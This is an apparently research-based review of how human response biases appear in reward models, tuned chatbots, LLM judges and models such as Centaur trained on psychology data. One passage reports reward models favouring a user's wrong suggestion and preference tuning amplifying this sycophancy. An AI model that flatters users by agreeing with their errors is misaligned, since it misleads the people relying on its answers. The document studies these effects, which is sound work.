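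This does not show that Reddit users vote for comments because a woman wrote them. Women may write more often about situations in which their experience is relevant, or the models may have learned that personal comments tend to get more votes. In Anthropic's data, a human identity might look out of place in a chatbot's answer. The models also compared copies that differed only in the opening statement, so, as with jargon, a tiny score advantage could produce a choice rate close to 100%. The fall in agreement from 79% to 61% is stronger evidence that the effect was large, because in that test the statement had to outweigh other differences between real comments.

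Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by adding random pairs of statements to copies of the training examples while keeping the original labels. The statements were then no longer related to which comment won, so relying on them helped the model less during training. After this training, the statements affected agreement with the votes much less, and overall accuracy barely changed. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, and vice versa, but not as much as training with the matching kind.

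### Order, confidence and agreement

Survey researchers would expect raters to favour answers in certain positions, but a standard reward model scores each answer separately, without information about where it appeared on the rater's screen. If developers randomised the order, raters' preference for the first answer would mainly make the differences between the model's scores too small, as in the earlier position example.

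A reward model can still have an order effect of its own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score each possible answer to multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option to different positions. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 28 percentage points for an older model based on DeBERTa and 8 to 17 points for four newer ones. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it was only 1 to 5 points for the newer models. The older model favoured the last option, while the newer ones tended to be more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last.

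These results are not evidence that reward models inherit an order effect from raters. Raters usually compare two complete answers, whereas these tests reordered the options within a question, and reward models seldom train on multiple-choice questions. The language model that a reward model starts from probably contributes to the effect. Two of the newer reward models were about the same size and were trained the same way, but one started from Llama and the other from Qwen. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, moving the correct one from first to last changed accuracy on mathematics by 24 points for the Llama version and 8 for the Qwen version. On another set of tasks, the change was zero for the Llama version and about 10 points for the Qwen version.

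Fein and colleagues also found that efforts to remove a bias can reverse it. They tested whether reward models could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, using a short and a long version of each correct solution. The older model chose the correct solution 50% of the time when it was short and 84% when it was long, so it rewarded length. One of the newer models, from the research institute AllenAI, chose the correct solution 81% of the time when it was short but only 56% when it was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that its developers overcorrected when they selected training data to avoid rewarding length. This penalty for length seems to come from that choice of data rather than from raters who dislike long answers.

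The reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. With "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" added to a correct answer, they ranked it above an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The models may have learned this penalty from raters who prefer confident answers, but the experiment did not compare the models with their training ratings, so it can't show where the penalty came from.

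There is better evidence that raters contribute to reward models' bias towards agreeing with users. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that, in human preference data, answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. They also cite a mathematical analysis by Itai Shapira and colleagues of how preference tuning can amplify such a bias. It is therefore plausible that models inherit the bias from raters and that tuning then amplifies it, though the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed did not necessarily train the five models. The weak preference for flattery in the controlled pairs doesn't contradict this, since people can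 dislike being told that their question is brilliant and still prefer an answer that supports their opinion.

The fifth bias Fein and colleagues measured was in writing style. Reward models scored text somewhat higher or lower when it resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. The reward models may have learned to recognise a familiar style from synthetic answers in the preference data, but the experiment did not separate this explanation from the influence of the language model each reward model was built from.

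To correct these biases, Fein and colleagues changed the reward models' internal calculations without retraining them. Just before a reward model calculates its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for examples with a feature, such as an expression of uncertainty, and subtracted the average for examples without it. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every new text:

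corrected h = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how strongly the feature is present. The correction almost eliminated the average penalty for uncertainty. It also raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long solutions from 56% to 76% without reducing its accuracy on short ones. After the length correction, accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The order effect shrank a lot in the older model but only modestly or not at all in most of the newer ones.

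This method did not work well for agreement with users. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, or caused other problems. The reward models seem to represent helpful and unhelpful agreement in much the same way, so removing one direction affects both. Writing style was also too closely connected with other features for a simple correction. Even where the method works, it does not show where a bias came from, since it can remove a feature whether the model learned it from raters, from curated data or before it was trained on any ratings.

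### Biases from before the ratings

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of a reward model's preferences come from this stage. The researchers gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one based on Llama favoured "Freedom".

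The new study compared ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions. Those based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma language models gave to these words, including in versions with no training after pretraining.

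They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset removed most of the gap, but both models still differed from a third one based on Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though its training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

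Both models learned from the same ratings, so the raters can't be the source of these differences. The experiments do not show which model, if either, is closer to what people value. The experiments also rely mainly on one-word answers, which are much simpler than most chatbot replies, although earlier tests with longer answers gave similar results.

The findings on identity statements seem to conflict with this, since the reward models' scores for those statements became more alike after training on the same data. Both results could hold if ratings override the original language model's preferences on some questions but not others. Training on Reddit votes may have pushed the models strongly towards comments that sound personal, whatever they had learned before. Preference data probably contain much less evidence about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever, so more of the language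 model's original preference would remain.

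## General-purpose language models answering survey questions

General-purpose language models learn from human text during pretraining, and most then go through preference tuning. Either stage could give them human response biases. Researchers who use these models to simulate survey respondents might want such biases, since real respondents have them, but developers who use the models to grade other models' answers would prefer to avoid them. Finding where a bias came from is harder than detecting it, and usually requires comparing a model before and after tuning.

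### Questions with known human biases

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys in five ways that usually shift people's answers. Each of nine models answered every version 50 times. The researchers measured the change, in percentage points, in how often a model chose the relevant options, and counted it as positive if it went in the same direction as people's answers usually do. For example, if 30% of a model's answers to a neutral question said the country was more united, and 40% did when the question began "Wouldn't you agree", the shift would be +10 points.

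The table gives the average shifts for three sizes of Llama 2, a model family Meta released in 2023. The chat versions had gone through both instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses to instructions, and preference tuning.

| Change to the question | Usual effect on people | Before tuning (7B, 13B, 70B) | Chat versions (7B, 13B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wouldn't you agree…?" | More agreement | +1.9, −11.9, +7.3 | +1.1, +1.9, +11.1 |
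| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Reluctance to forbid | −60.4, −55.1, −42.2 | −7.1, −7.3, +4.0 |
| Options in reverse order | Preference for options near the top | +24.9, +45.8, +5.1 | −9.8, −9.3, −0.5 |
| No middle option | More moderate answers | +1.1, −3.5, +12.2 | +20.1, +21.3, +26.5 |
| "Don't know" added | Fewer middle answers | +4.3, +4.1, +2.4 | −1.3, −0.2, +1.6 |

None of the nine models matched people on all five response biases. Of the 45 average shifts, 22 were significantly in the same direction as people's, nine were significantly in the opposite direction, and 14 were not significant.

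As a control, the researchers misspelled the original questions, for example by scrambling the letters inside words. People can usually understand misspelled words, so a model that responds as people do should react to the new wording but not to the misspellings. All nine models reacted to at least some misspellings. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading question raised agreement by 5.5 points, but misspellings lowered the share choosing the same option by 12 to 29 points. Because the model is so sensitive to spelling, its small shift in the human direction is weak evidence of a human-like bias.

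Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models behave least like people. For Llama 2, this is partly because the chat versions reacted less to the altered wording. They had fewer significant shifts in the human direction than the untuned versions (five versus nine), but also fewer in the opposite direction (two versus five). The chat versions were more sensitive to misspellings. Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 model with instruction tuning but no preference tuning, shifted significantly in the human direction on four of the five biases and reversed none. This might mean that preference tuning, rather than instruction tuning, makes responses less humanlike, but Solar's developers also used different training data.

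The researchers took the human effects from earlier studies and did not ask people the altered questions, so their results can show whether models and people shift in the same direction, but not whether the shifts are the same size. As printed, the formula for the order effect compares how often a model chose the option originally listed last, after it was moved to the top, with how often it chose the option originally listed first, when that was at the top. These are different options, so the figure could differ from zero without any order effect.

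### A preference for the last option

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) compared the same option in both positions. They gave nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each model answered the original and eleven altered versions of each question 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

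All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the frequency rose by over 2,000%, so the model must have chosen the option less than 5% of the time when it came first. People tend to favour early options in a written questionnaire and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud, so the models responded to written text somewhat as people respond to speech. The researchers did not test any untuned models, so they can't say whether tuning caused this preference.

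Other human biases appeared only in some models. Several of the larger ones answered closer to the centre of the scale when it had a middle option, while the smaller ones were inconsistent or unaffected. Removing the "don't know" option moved a few models' answers slightly towards the centre and hardly affected others.

Larger models also seemed more robust. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers to more than half of the questions after an alteration, compared with under 5% on average for the smallest Llama model. But requiring an exact match penalises models whose answers vary. Even if the question were unaltered, a model that picks between two options at random would match its earlier tally of 25 answers only about 11% of the time, while a model that always gives the same answer would match every time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the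 smaller models varied more when asked the same question repeatedly, so part of the gap comes from requiring an exact match.

### Direction and size in newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured both the direction and the size of six biases in seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The 30 scenarios, five per bias, came from a collection of 30,000 tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario has a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. In one anchoring test from the collection, the neutral version asks what level to allocate for some purpose, and the other first asks whether the level should be more than 74%. A model picks from 7 or 11 numbered options, and its score is

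score = direction × (average answer to the biased version − average answer to the neutral version) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The direction is 1 if people's answers usually rise and −1 if they usually fall, so a positive score means the model's answers shifted the same way. If people's answers usually rise and a model's average goes from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-option scale, its score is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. For anchoring, this score differs from the anchoring index because it ignores how far away the anchor was.

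| Bias | Human tendency | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Moving towards a number seen beforehand | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Taking more risks when options mention losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Giving losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | Favouring evidence for an existing belief | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
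| Escalation of commitment | Persisting with a failing plan | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Overrating what comes easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were negative in all seven, but of these four, only framing was significant in a test that allowed for the small number of scenarios. Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios alone would not make seven models agree on the direction. But all seven models answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so one oddly written scenario could have pushed them all the same way. Malberg and colleagues had found shifts in the human direction across 20 earlier models. Kraishan's newer models, smaller set of scenarios or different scoring could explain the disagreement.

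A negative score isn't always a mistake. Kraishan notes that someone maximising their expected winnings would also score below zero on the loss aversion tests. If so, the two versions differ in a way that matters to the decision, and the models may just be calculating expected winnings.

A simple average can hide sensitivity to the wording, because a score of +0.3 in one scenario cancels a score of −0.3 in another. Kraishan therefore also compared the absolute values of the scores. Models that reason at length before answering did no better on this measure than similar models that answer directly. Asking models to restate the anchor first reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which was not quite statistically significant.

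### Before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared several models with their tuned successors to find out where such biases come from. One test measured the certainty effect, in which people who prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 often switch to the $3,000 when the chances are 80% and 100%, although the ratio between the chances is the same. The bias score is how much more often a model chooses the $3,000 when it is certain. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for an instruction-tuned successor and 0.67 for a later version whose training also included preference tuning. OpenAI did not publish all the differences between these versions, so other changes may have contributed. Tuning also strengthened belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Results were mixed for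 the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more appealing.

A score near zero can also mean that a model's answers did not depend on the content of the question. In the attraction tests, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The GPT models that were better at logic also showed more belief bias. Tuning may therefore have made models respond to the details of a question, including those that mislead people.

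*Instructed to Bias* left open whether the biases came from the tuning data or from the original models. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two models, OLMo and T5, separately on their own and each other's instruction datasets. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If the instruction data determined the biases, models that shared a dataset should have had similar scores.

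Scores were more alike among models that started from the same original model than among models trained on the same dataset. On a measure of how distinct groups are, where 1 means clearly separate and 0 means overlapping, grouping by original model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Both figures are low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern. These results fit the finding that reward models keep some preferences from the language models they start from. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so the text may not be the whole explanation.

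The two experiments are compatible. On one measure of belief bias, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 with tuning, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the tuning datasets were swapped, most versions of T5 still had positive scores and most versions of OLMo still had negative ones. Tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction depended on the original model. But the swapped datasets contained example responses rather than people's preferences between answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about preference tuning.

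Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Dolan (2025) describes four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, four chatbot models recommended inaction more often than 285 people did. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

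Separating these two tendencies requires questions in which "no" sometimes means acting. Suppose a model advises reporting a fraud 20% of the time when the question is "Should I report it?" and 60% of the time when it is "Should I keep quiet?" The 40-point gap reflects the preference for "no". Comparing the 40% average with people's answers shows whether the model leans towards inaction. A second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent questions like these. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third study found both biases in the models' advice on everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

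The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the untuned version did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. People had no general tendency to say "no", so the chat version probably did not learn this tendency by imitating their answers to such questions. Maier attributes the biases to tuning the model towards what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. For example, raters might prefer cautious advice without being inclined to say "no" themselves. The model could then have learned the bias from unbiased ratings, as reward models may have done with jargon.

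These experiments conflict on what tuning does:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before and after chat tuning (Tjuatja and colleagues) | Fewer shifts in the human direction, more sensitivity to misspellings |
| GPT-3, T5 and Mistral against tuned successors (Itzhak and colleagues, 2023) | Stronger certainty effect and belief bias |
| OLMo and T5 with swapped instruction data (Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) | Biases depended more on the original model than on the data |
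| Llama 3.1 before and after chat tuning (Cheung and colleagues) | Strong biases towards inaction and "no" |

The results may conflict partly because the experiments measured different biases. Tuning could make a model less sensitive to the word "forbid" and more cautious about moral advice. The kind of tuning also differed, and none of the Llama comparisons separates the effect of people's preferences from the rest of chat tuning. None of the experiments varied the conditions under which raters gave their preferences. The experiments show that biases can appear, grow or shrink during tuning, but they do not show that a model inherited a response bias from its raters.

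### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score another model's work. If a draft fails, the system may ask for a revision and show the judge the earlier score when it grades the new version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score acts as an anchor, pulling the new score toward it. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts stayed the same, but the prompt contained either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, without telling the judges.

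Of 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score. The full history lowered the average score from seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. With only 20 texts, the drop in Claude's average score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14 points.

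If the earlier score acts as an anchor, a low one should pull the new score down further than a high one. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts. The model gave a piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 without any history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The probabilities it gave to each possible score were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

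For a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. This corresponds to an anchor weight w of 0.27, within the range for people who saw a recommender's predictions. The model gave the summary 4.25 without any history, and the earlier scores averaged 2.48, so the anchoring formula gives 0.73 × 4.25 + 0.27 × 2.48 = 3.77, close to the actual average of 3.82.

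Instructions to the judge did not eliminate the drop in scores. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse the summary step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. When GPT-4.1 was told to disregard the history, the drop no longer depended on how high the earlier score was, but it was still 0.46 points. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a related bias, in which the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt shifts the judge's scores.

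### Bias or reasonable use of evidence

A judge that treats an earlier score as genuine has some reason to use it. The best way to combine two independent opinions is to give more weight to the more reliable one. A weight of 0.27 for the earlier score would be right if the earlier judge's errors had about 2.7 times the variance of the new judge's. People in the sitcom experiment also seemed to give less weight to a predicted rating from a recommender still in development.

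An earlier score describes an earlier draft, so it is weaker evidence about a revision. A judge that lowers its score by the same amount after a 1.0 as after a 3.9 also isn't using the value of the earlier score. It might be reacting to the earlier failure, since every earlier score was below the pass mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that the prompt with a score also had a different layout, and that a similar prompt with an irrelevant number would help separate these explanations. The drop that remained after the instruction to disregard the history is the hardest to defend as a reasonable use of evidence.

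*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests deciding whether to keep a bias in a model by how well it works in practice. Kapetanovic and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a company's system for checking whether messages comply with its rules. An older classifier had sorted 441 messages into three categories, and people had established the correct labels. GPT-4.1 then labelled the messages with and without seeing an earlier label, which was always wrong:

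- The older classifier had mislabelled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly on its own and 11.3% after seeing the classifier's label.
- The classifier had labelled the other 219 correctly, so the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label instead. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Telling it to disregard the history prevented this loss, unlike in the test with the summary.

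Wrong labels do harm, but in real use many of the earlier labels would be right. GPT-4.1 on its own was correct on 215 of the 441 messages (49%), about the same as the older classifier's 50%, so giving the classifier's label some weight was not obviously unreasonable. If GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's real labels, it would lose 23 correct answers in the first group, and its accuracy in the second group would have to rise from 76% to at least 87% to make up for them. The experiment can't show whether it would, because GPT-4.1 never saw a correct label.

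## Language models trained on people's experimental and survey answers

Some researchers train language models to predict the answers people gave in experiments and surveys, so that the models can stand in for human participants. A model that predicted these answers perfectly would reproduce every response bias in them.

A model may learn a bias only in part. Suppose it is trained on the prices people named for wine after a question that mentioned either $10 or $80. If it predicts higher prices after the higher number, it has learned the anchoring effect for wine. It might still fail to predict the effect for a chair, or for an anchor of $300. A researcher who wants to try out a new survey on the model needs it to reproduce the bias on new questions.

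### How Centaur learned from experiments

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines.

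The researchers rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then every trial, choice and result in order. They trained Centaur to give a high probability to each choice, given all the text before it. Centaur therefore receives as input many of the conditions under which a question was asked, such as the instructions and earlier trials, so it could reproduce a response bias as well as inherit one.

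The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments outside the training data. One changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, one had three slot machines (the training data had games with two or more than three), and one tested logical reasoning. The table shows the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower values mean better predictions.

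| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

The 0.44 in the first row means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though the difference was not significant in one of them.

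Binz and colleagues also measured ten human tendencies with CogBench, a set of tests based on psychology experiments. Centaur was closer to people than Llama was on all ten, but only five of the differences were significant. The difference was significant for temporal discounting, the preference for smaller rewards that arrive sooner, but not for optimism bias, in which people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. The ten tendencies mostly concern how people learn and choose rather than how their answers shift with the way a question is asked, and the article reports no test of anchoring or framing.

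### Instructions and earlier answers

Much of Centaur's accuracy comes from having a person's earlier answers in its input. Binz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later rewards. With the whole session as input, Centaur fit people's answers better than the maximum they had estimated was possible given the randomness in those answers. When it predicted each answer separately, it reached only about half of that maximum, though it still matched the specialised models.

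A model that sees a person's earlier answers can reproduce a bias in them without having learned what causes it. Suppose people price ten bottles of wine, and half the people see a high number before each bottle while the other half see a low one. After seeing nine high prices from the same person, a model can predict a high tenth price by continuing the pattern. It would be accurate for both groups even if it ignored the numbers they were shown. Only its prediction for the first bottle, when it has no earlier prices to continue from, would show whether it had learned the anchoring effect.

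Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depends on the instructions. They altered the input for the four tasks on which it had performed best:

- **No instructions.** Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks.
- **A misleading instruction.** The new text told the model always to output the letter J. Centaur again did better than the specialised models on all four tasks.
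- **Only the choices.** With the descriptions of the trials removed as well, Centaur still did better on two of the four.

Centaur did significantly worse with every altered version than with the original text, so it made some use of what was missing. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice. Xie and Zhu had reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after removing only the crucial information from the instructions.

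The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this conclusion. The people in the experiments never saw it, and the record of their session shows them pressing other keys, so a model predicting their choices should have ignored it even if it understood it. The other two tests are more informative about response biases. Framing effects often come from wording in the instructions. If a model can predict most choices without the instructions, learning how their wording shifts answers does little to improve its predictions during training.

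*Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur also behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour shows a similar process, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. This second objection matters less here because a response bias is a statistical regularity that a model could inherit without thinking as people do.

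Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms. Live Science asked them about a later critical study but had received no response when it published its article.

### Centaur as a simulated participant

In three experiments, Binz and colleagues had Centaur take the place of a participant, so it built on its own earlier answers instead of a person's. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. Centaur won about as many points as people did (an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8) and tried out uncertain options to a similar extent.

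Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran the same task in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and looked at how the choices changed over time. People explore more when they have six choices than when they have one, and then pick the better machine more and more often. Centaur's choices showed neither pattern. Different sequences of choices can produce similar average scores, but this does not explain why the two teams disagree about exploration.

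In another test by Namazova and colleagues, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. People usually switch machines within several trials of such a change. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted more as people do, even though it was worse than Centaur at predicting choices one at a time. (The choices in that prediction test came from a simple learning model, not from people.)

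A model can predict people's choices well but simulate them poorly. When people choose between machines and mostly repeat their last choice, a model that always predicts a repeat is right on nearly every trial, but when it runs on its own it never changes machines. Similarly, a model could predict biased survey answers well when it sees a person's earlier answers, yet fail to show the bias as a simulated respondent.

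Centaur also had trouble with a simple game that provides no earlier choices to base a prediction on. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024), two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best request is therefore 19 against someone who asks for 20, 18 against someone who asks for 19, and so on. People typically asked for 17, which takes three steps of this reasoning.

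Gao and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the human pattern. It did better on the economic games that Binz and colleagues had tested it on, possibly because those came from a study of repeated games, where earlier rounds give clues to how a person plays.

Of the models and methods Gao and colleagues tried, only a version of GPT-4o that they trained on human results from this game matched people's answers. They believe it merely mimics those results. If so, it can reproduce the human pattern in a task it was trained on but not in a new one.

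### Gambles answered online and in the laboratory

Part of Centaur's training data comes from choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between gambles in more than 13,000 problems. The participants answered online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared these choices with those of 446 people who had answered 150 similar problems in laboratories at two Israeli universities.

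The neural networks, which were much simpler than language models, learned to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble. They all had the same design and were first trained on artificial choices from a psychological model. The table shows their typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points, on problems held back from training.

| Training data | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
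|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Online | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Laboratory, with decision noise added | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Each of the first two networks predicted choices from its own setting better than the other network did. The hate speech classifiers had no such advantage on labels from their own screen design. When Thomas and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions for the same gambles, the online network predicted less extreme splits in people's choices. The difference between the two networks' predictions depended on how clearly one gamble was better than the other.

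Thomas and colleagues suspected that people online guessed more often or chose less carefully than people in the laboratory. Suppose 90% of people in the laboratory choose the better of two gambles, and a fifth of the people online guess. The online share is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Collecting more answers does not correct this, because guesses pull every uneven split towards 50%. Adding guessing and other random errors to the laboratory network's predictions accounted for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets. It also made the predictions worse for the laboratory (last row of the table), as expected if people there guessed less.

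This is good evidence that a model reflects the conditions under which its data were collected. But participants were not randomly assigned to the laboratory or the website, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The gambles also differed between the datasets, though comparing both networks on the same gambles partly controls for this.

Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, includes both online choices and laboratory choices between gambles. A long record of a person's choices could help Centaur estimate how carefully that person chooses. Without such a record, and unless the instructions show whether the setting is online or a laboratory, its best prediction is a blend of careful laboratory choices and noisier online ones.

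### Models trained on opinion surveys

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four language models to predict how groups of Americans answer opinion questions. The training data came from 3,229 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. The models received each question with a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and learned to predict the share of the group that chose each option.

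The researchers measured how far answers would have to move along the answer scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. On Pew questions from other surveys, training reduced this distance from 0.138 to 0.094 for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, and by 37% to 40% for the three smaller models. The trained models still made sizeable errors, since resampling the real respondents gives a distance of 0.031 and giving every option an equal share gives 0.178. Training also improved predictions for questions from a different organisation's survey and for groups not in the training data.

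Training on human answers can also weaken a model's tendency to favor one answer letter, which people do not share. The chat version of Llama 2 7B tended to put most of its probability on a single letter, such as A, which gave it a distance of 0.308, far worse than giving each option equal probability. Training on the survey data reduced the distance to 0.109. This does not show whether the order of the options now affects the model as it affects people.

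Suh and colleagues did not test the models for order or wording effects, and their data preparation removed some of the information needed to learn these effects. They left out questions that depended on earlier ones and had GPT-4o lightly reword others. In one of their examples, GPT-4o removed "On a different subject" from the start of a question. In another, it removed the square brackets around "a good thing or a bad thing", which probably marked phrases whose order varied between respondents.

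The models also received each question without the ones that came before it in the survey. If an earlier question made people more willing to admit foreign reporters, for example, a model could learn the shifted answers but not how they depend on question order. The input does include the question's wording, but if a question appears in only one version, the data do not show how people would have answered another.

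Other researchers have extended this approach beyond the United States. Yong Cao and colleagues, for instance, trained language models on the World Values Survey to predict how people in different countries would answer.

### Predicting the effect of a new condition

Experiments are better training data for this purpose than opinion polls because they deliberately vary the conditions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The best model's predictions for studies not in the training data were 26% closer to people's answers than the predictions of the language model it started from. When the researchers trained a model on some conditions of a study and tested it on the others, the improvement was 71%.

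The second result comes close to a test of response bias, but a model could improve this much without learning the effect of any condition. Suppose 50% of people agree with a statement in its original wording and 60% agree when it is reworded. An untrained model predicts 20% for both versions. After training on answers to the original wording, it predicts 50% for both. Its error on the reworded version falls from 40 points to 10, a 75% improvement, but it still predicts that the wording has no effect. A direct test would compare the predicted gap between the two versions (zero in this example) with the real gap (10 points).

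There appears to be no published test of whether a language model trained on people's answers carries anchoring or framing bias over to questions it has not seen.

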